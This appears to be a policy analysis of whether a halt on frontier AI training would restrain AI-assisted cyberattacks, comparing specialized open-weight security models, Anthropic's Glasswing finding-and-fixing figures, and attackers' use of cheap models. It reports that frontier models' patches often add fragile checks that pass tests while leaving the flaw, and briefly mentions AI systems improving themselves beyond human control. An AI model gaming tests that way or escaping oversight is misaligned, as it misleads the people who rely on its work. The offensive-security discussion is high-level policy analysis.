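### Longer and repeated runs

A weaker model can sometimes compensate by using more tokens. In Provos's workflow, GLM 5.1 used about 27 million tokens per investigation, while Claude Opus and Sonnet used roughly 10 million. GLM's tokens are cheap, so an investigation cost around $30, about the same as with Sonnet.

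Repeating a run can also help, depending on how the developer combines the results. Majority votes barely helped VulnLLM-R, but a developer searching for flaws can keep every finding that a later check confirms. Google's agent calls Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times for each report, and Popa and Flynn found that the model kept discovering new vulnerabilities as attempts increased. *Beyond the Safeguards*, by the security vendor Edera, likewise says that repeated passes narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models. It reports that GLM-5.2 found 16 of 26 known vulnerabilities and the best closed model found 23, but does not say how many passes it would take to close the gap.

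Repeated runs must eventually find fewer new flaws, because a model finds the easy ones early. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. In each run, a model has a one-in-two chance of finding each of 30 flaws and a one-in-ten chance of finding each of another 30, and it cannot find the last 40 at all. On average, one run finds about 18 flaws, five runs find about 41 and twenty runs find about 56. No number of runs can find more than 60.

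Real programs seem to contain flaws of that last kind. Some of AISLE's 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities were missed by every model that Fort ran in his simple scanner. To find those, a defender would probably need a better scaffold or model.

### Cheaper and better training methods

New training methods can improve a specialized model while its base model and teachers stay the same. Nie and colleagues trained an early version of VulnLLM-R on its teachers' unfiltered answers. Filtering the answers, adding hints for the hard cases and then training on shortened reasoning raised the F1 from 0.675 to 0.723 on Python, from 0.570 to 0.737 on C and from 0.690 to 0.870 on Java. On types of C flaw that were missing from the training data, the F1 rose from 0.359 to 0.776. These gains are larger than most of the team's gains from using a newer or larger base model.

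A small model can gain a lot on a narrow task and still be unreliable. According to Hugging Face's *Antares-350M*, Cisco's smallest Antares model scored an F1 of only 0.135 on the test where it beat much larger general models, including GPT-5 Mini.

Many attempts to improve these models have also failed. Besides reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues tried training the model to prefer shorter correct answers, which cut its F1 on Java to 0.607. Adding 17,000 general examples from mathematics, science and coding did not help either. Each success also leaves less to fix. Once a team has stopped training on wrong answers, for example, it needs a new idea to improve the model further. How quickly teams would find new ideas during a halt depends partly on whether the halt restricts research, as MIRI's treaty would.

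### Three kinds of halt

All of these gains came while general models were also improving, so nobody knows how large they would be otherwise. Fort's team checked its scanner's findings with AI coding assistants, and Provos used Claude Opus to work out the method that he later built into his workflow. GLM-5.3 comes closest to a test of specialized training alone, because its pretrained model stayed fixed. But it came out only about two months after GLM-5.2, too soon to show whether gains would continue into a second year. A halt could also speed up specialized work, if laboratories that could no longer train larger general models moved their researchers and chips to security. Predictions about the effects of different halts are therefore inferences from how developers build these models now.

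If governments stopped frontier training but left released open-weight models in use, a security firm could keep training GLM-5.3-Flash or gpt-oss-120b indefinitely, and all four sources of improvement would remain. Base models might keep improving for a time, since laboratories could publish models finished before the halt or new ones small enough to be legal. A limit on pretraining loss would allow further gains like GLM-5.3's, but MIRI's limit on post-training might not, depending on how much compute Z.ai used. If the halt also covered large post-training runs, specialized models would probably improve quickly at first, as firms applied known methods to the last good base model, and then more slowly.

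A halt that also stopped new open-weight releases would hurt independent firms more than large ones. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could keep building security versions of their own closed models, while Cantina would be limited to models that were already public. Independent firms could still buy answers from a closed model and train on them, if its owner allowed that, but they could not see the full probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Other firms can now build on apex-flash-1 because Cantina published it. If the rule also banned releases of specialized models like this one, each firm would have to repeat the others' work.

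Companies can create a milder version of this situation without government action. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios. Cantina could still build on the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

If some countries stayed out of the halt, new base models would keep appearing and specialized models would lose the least. Axios reports that Chinese laboratories are continuing security training on their open-weight models while some American ones slow their releases. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Futures Project believes Chinese progress depends on distilling American models. If so, it might slow once those models stopped improving. But Chinese developers could still use the existing ones as teachers, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a laboratory can gain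 from a pretrained model it already has. American firms could build on the Chinese open-weight models unless American law also forbade downloading them.

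## What the escape means for defenders and for attackers

Most halts would leave specialized security tools legal, and the tools would probably keep improving for a time. This helps defenders, but attackers can download the same open-weight models, run the same fuzzers and copy the same published training recipes. This suggests that a halt that barely hinders defenders will tend not to restrain attackers much either.

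### The same tools on both sides

A halt would affect defenders and attackers only to the extent that the tools it leaves unrestricted fail to meet their needs. If those tools meet the same share of each side's needs, the halt cannot be both painless for defenders and severe for attackers.

In a hypothetical year under a halt, with made-up numbers, defenders and attackers each want AI for 1,000 tasks, and unrestricted tools can do 800 of them on each side. D and A are both 0.8, so each side loses AI help on 200 tasks. If specialized tools improve until they can do 950, each side loses help on only 50.

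The halt affects the two sides unequally if their tasks differ. Suppose the defenders' tasks are 600 searches for flaws and 400 repairs, while the attackers' are 400 searches and 600 exploits. Unrestricted tools succeed at 90% of the searches, 65% of the repairs and 30% of the exploits. D is still 0.8, because 540 searches and 260 repairs make 800. But A falls to 0.54, from 360 searches and 180 exploits. The halt therefore denies attackers 46% of their tasks and defenders 20%. The figure for exploits is low because the frontier models' lead in the tests was widest at that stage.

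Counting tasks makes the halt look stronger than it would be, because most attackers do not need any particular exploit. A criminal who wants any way into a company can try ten flaws. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A defender who repairs 65% of the same ten flaws leaves three or four open. Against a hardened target, if only 2% of attempts work, which is about the share of OpenAI's Linux exploits that worked on Google's hardened system, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 18%. A is therefore close to 1 for a criminal who will take any victim, and much lower for a spy agency that has to get into one well-defended network.

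### Why false reports hurt defenders more

Defenders also find it harder to automate their work. The Record's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* reports an argument made in September 2026 by David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An automated attack has a clear measure of success, such as whether the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator, but defensive work often has none. Defenders also act on live systems, where a patch that takes down remote access can do as much damage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

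His argument applies to false positives too. Suppose an inexpensive tool produces 1,000 reports, of which 50 are true. An attacker can have a program try each one on a private copy of the software and discard the failures unread. The software's maintainers can do the same for many memory errors, but for a suspected permission flaw, someone usually has to work out how the software is supposed to behave. At half an hour each, 1,000 reports would take one person about three months. False reports therefore lower D more than A, which works against the effect of the exploit gap.

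The maintainers of curl have had this problem with both cheap tools and frontier models. They had already stopped paying for reports, a decision Fort blames on false reports. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in May curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five "confirmed" findings from Anthropic's Mythos model, of which only one, a low-severity flaw, held up after hours of checking. Since October 26, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed as public issues because there were so many. This saves private back-and-forth, but attackers can read public issues too.

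Stenberg received a larger batch of 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 of them, of which curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. That is a rejection rate of about three-quarters among the assessed reports. Curl may be an extreme case, because so many people have already searched it that few real flaws remain.

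### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The best public record of this process comes from Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic has given selected organizations access to its strongest models since April 2026. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count. The table shows the figures for November 2 (Anthropic 2026).

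| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 629 |

Human review is the first bottleneck. More than 31,000 candidate flaws had no outside review, and clearing them at 1,000 a month, slightly faster than the average since April, would take over two and a half years. The backlog is growing. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between September 8 and November 2. Anthropic says that it and its partners have also confirmed many flaws that they have not yet reported to maintainers because they lack the capacity.

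Anthropic responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for projects that sign up. Of the 5,087 findings that reached maintainers, 3,225 went to them directly, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94.2% covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, so it does not conflict with curl's experience.

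Fixing is the second bottleneck, though estimates of how bad it is depend on how fixes are counted. Poireault reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, used the status of each entry in Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 findings marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings they received. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic also counts 629 findings for which maintainers have released a fix, regardless of ledger status, which raises the share to 12%. The higher figure is probably nearer the truth, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed.

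Both rates will probably rise, because most of the ledger's entries are less than two months old. Poireault's magazine, citing Moody's, reported in October that even vulnerabilities under active attack typically take three months to patch. But age does not explain everything, because the ledger already had 2,736 entries in September, with 202 marked fixed, and eight weeks later that number had risen by only 15.

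Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are therefore not evidence of what other people find, though VulnCheck also reads them as a sign that others are finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic discovered that it had reported many of these repeats to maintainers, which added to their burden.

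People using different tools sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck's earlier post on the ledger describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. How often this happens matters to both sides, because a repair hinders an attacker only if the attacker would have found the same flaw. In the simple model that fits Echo's counts, a program contains about 288 flaws and each search finds a random sixth of them. If a defender runs one search and repairs everything it finds, an attacker's search will find about 40 flaws instead of 48. After thirteen searches with complete repairs, the attacker's search will find about four. Defenders therefore gain from repeated cheap searches, but only if they can fix everything the searches find.

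OpenAI's Linux run gives another reason to think that finding flaws is not always the main obstacle. The run produced a draft patch for each of its 948 flaws, but a third of them were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. An attacker could have learned of those 300 or so flaws without a frontier model, although turning them into exploits would still have taken skill. The kernel's maintainers still have to accept the draft patches, but some maintainers welcome good AI reports. Anthropic says that open-source projects used to receive mostly worthless reports from language models and now receive high-quality ones, and it links to a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as an example.

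### Where better models would still help with repairs

A halt would prevent the development of models that are better at fixing flaws as well as finding them, and current models still have plenty of room to improve at fixing them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information and the method, which ranged from a single attempt to free exploration of the code. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

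Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable routes through the code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The team concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and a missing length check like FreeBSD's is much easier to repair. The models are also older than GPT-6 Cyber. Still, the 65% for repairs in the hypothetical example seems high for hard flaws, and the result suggests that defenders could gain a lot from a better model.

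Incomplete repairs may also help attackers more than before. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by building on another model's progress in breaking into a system. RAND warns that agents may exploit partly patched systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest.

Companies with paid staff and control of their own code do better than volunteers. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Cornelißen notes that the public ledger omits repairs like these and so understates what defenders gained from frontier models. However, Anthropic chose the examples, and a count of patches does not measure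 how serious the flaws were.

Cornelißen also runs a small flaw-finding project. It has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits the checking, since every report includes a reproducible demonstration of the flaw. His project sent an average of eight reports to each project and Anthropic sent about seven and a half, so the number per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. Anthropic's reports are probably newer, and many went to popular projects that also receive reports from others. Even so, the comparison suggests that defenders could fix far more flaws with existing models if they spent more on checking, which a training halt wouldn't prevent.

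### What attackers use now

Attackers already make heavy use of cheap models. In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are attack scaffolds that security testers originally built to test their clients' defenses. The resellers sell access to models that attackers would otherwise have to use through a company's own service.

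The NCSC named six frameworks and said Artex was getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The frameworks are faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers working without such tools, and they cost little to run at scale. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers in many sectors handing more of the work to machines.

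The NCSC said that the weaknesses under attack were not new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Attackers can now find a forgotten password key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency added that basic security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones may not be. For these attackers A is already close to 1, and a halt on frontier training would hardly affect them.

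The British evidence covers attacks that someone noticed, so it probably overrepresents clumsy ones. Skilled attackers may depend more on frontier models. In an earlier assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC judged that only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models.

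Criminals are getting specialized models too. Security Affairs' *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* relays a report in which the security company Resecurity lists CyberStrike-OffSec-35B among the tools that have made it easier to find and exploit vulnerabilities. If the "35B" in its name means 35 billion parameters, fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take at most 6 × (35 × 10⁹) × 10⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about one-fiftieth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

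VulnCheck's figures on exploitation also suggest that attackers are not short of flaws. It estimates that they exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, which would be about 1,300 of the 93,450 recorded by November 9. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate. Newer flaws have had less time to attract attackers, and chance may account for some of the gap. The count also misses undetected exploitation, such as a spy agency's use of a secret flaw. But because the rate is so low, doubling the number of known flaws is unlikely to double the number of attacks.

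### What a halt could still achieve

Even if every specialized tool escaped a halt, the halt could still prevent the next jump in general ability, and recent jumps have given attackers abilities that small models have not matched. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but the next generation did so in every completed run. A halt before that generation would have left attackers without this ability, however many fuzzers and fine-tuned models they had. It would most hold back attackers with difficult targets, such as power grids and military networks, because cheap tools already work against easy ones.

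Attackers would continue to improve after a halt, because free models would keep approaching the level at which the frontier stopped. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5, and an independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks, though weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Attackers would therefore probably benefit as free models caught up over a few more months, unless the halt also stopped the developers who are behind. After that, attackers would improve mainly through scaffolds and specialized training.

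Defenders could use a halt to repair flaws. The halt alone would not shorten their queue of reports, since existing models produced the latest 12,000 candidate flaws. But if companies paid more people to check reports and write patches, those people would not get many new findings from a stronger model every few months.

However, a halt would also take away defenders' head start. New frontier models now often reach approved defenders before the public. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October Anthropic merged its access programs for security work into three tiers. Without a halt, a defender in the highest tier would have the next model before most attackers could buy or steal access to it. With a halt, neither side would have it, and attackers would lose less because they would have received it later. But a lead of a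 few months helps little if patches take longer than that. Defenders also want new models for more than finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also covers strengthening systems in advance and detecting threats, and a small model that reads source code would not replace a frontier model for all of that work.

### What defenders would lose under a stricter rule

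Drafters could prevent this escape by extending the rules to small fine-tunes. Law-abiding defenders would then lose updates to specialized models that general models do not easily replace. Companies that cannot send their code to an outside provider would get no new versions of models small enough to run on their own machines. SuperIntel's customers would get no further improvements to a model whose main advantage was a low false alarm rate, which matters because checking reports is one of the worst bottlenecks. Buyers of cheap models like apex-flash-1 would have to keep the current version or pay more for a general one. All of them could keep using existing models, but those would become less useful as software and attacks changed.

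Attackers would lose much less. A criminal can ignore the rule and fine-tune a downloaded model on rented chips in a few hours, and an inspector would have little chance of noticing. In the first hypothetical example, a strict rule might lower D from 0.8 to 0.6 and leave A at 0.8. Defenders would then lose 40% of what they want and attackers 20%, which is worse than letting the tools escape the halt.

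Large specialized models are different, because training a security version of a frontier model takes a data center that inspectors can watch and a base model that most attackers do not have. A rule that stopped such training would deny attackers a future version that they might steal or rent, but it would also deny defenders some of their best tools. This suggests that if drafters want to restrain attackers by limiting specialized training, the large runs are where a rule could work.

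### Hacking as the trigger for a broader halt

People who want a halt for other reasons could accept all this and still support one. A fine-tuned model that reads C code is not a step toward the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent. For MIRI, dangerous hacking skill would be a warning about general ability, as when Mythos Preview became good at exploits without being trained to hack. Amodei, though he opposes a full stop, also worries about AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Someone who shares these concerns could say that a halt succeeds if it stops the most general and capable systems, even if the number of ordinary break-ins stays the same.

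This reply is consistent, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the halt would make computer networks much safer. A government that called a halt after a hacking scare would probably promise safer networks anyway. If attacks with cheap tools then kept rising, voters and legislators could reasonably conclude that the halt had failed, even though it had never covered those tools.

The halt's purpose also affects when it should end. If it ends when hacking is no longer dangerous, open-weight models and specialized tools could keep it in force for years, because the danger from them would remain whatever the laboratories did. If it ends when developers can show that they control their most capable models, the number of attacks is the wrong thing to measure. If the text specifies only what triggers the halt, governments would be left to argue over which end condition they had agreed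 to.
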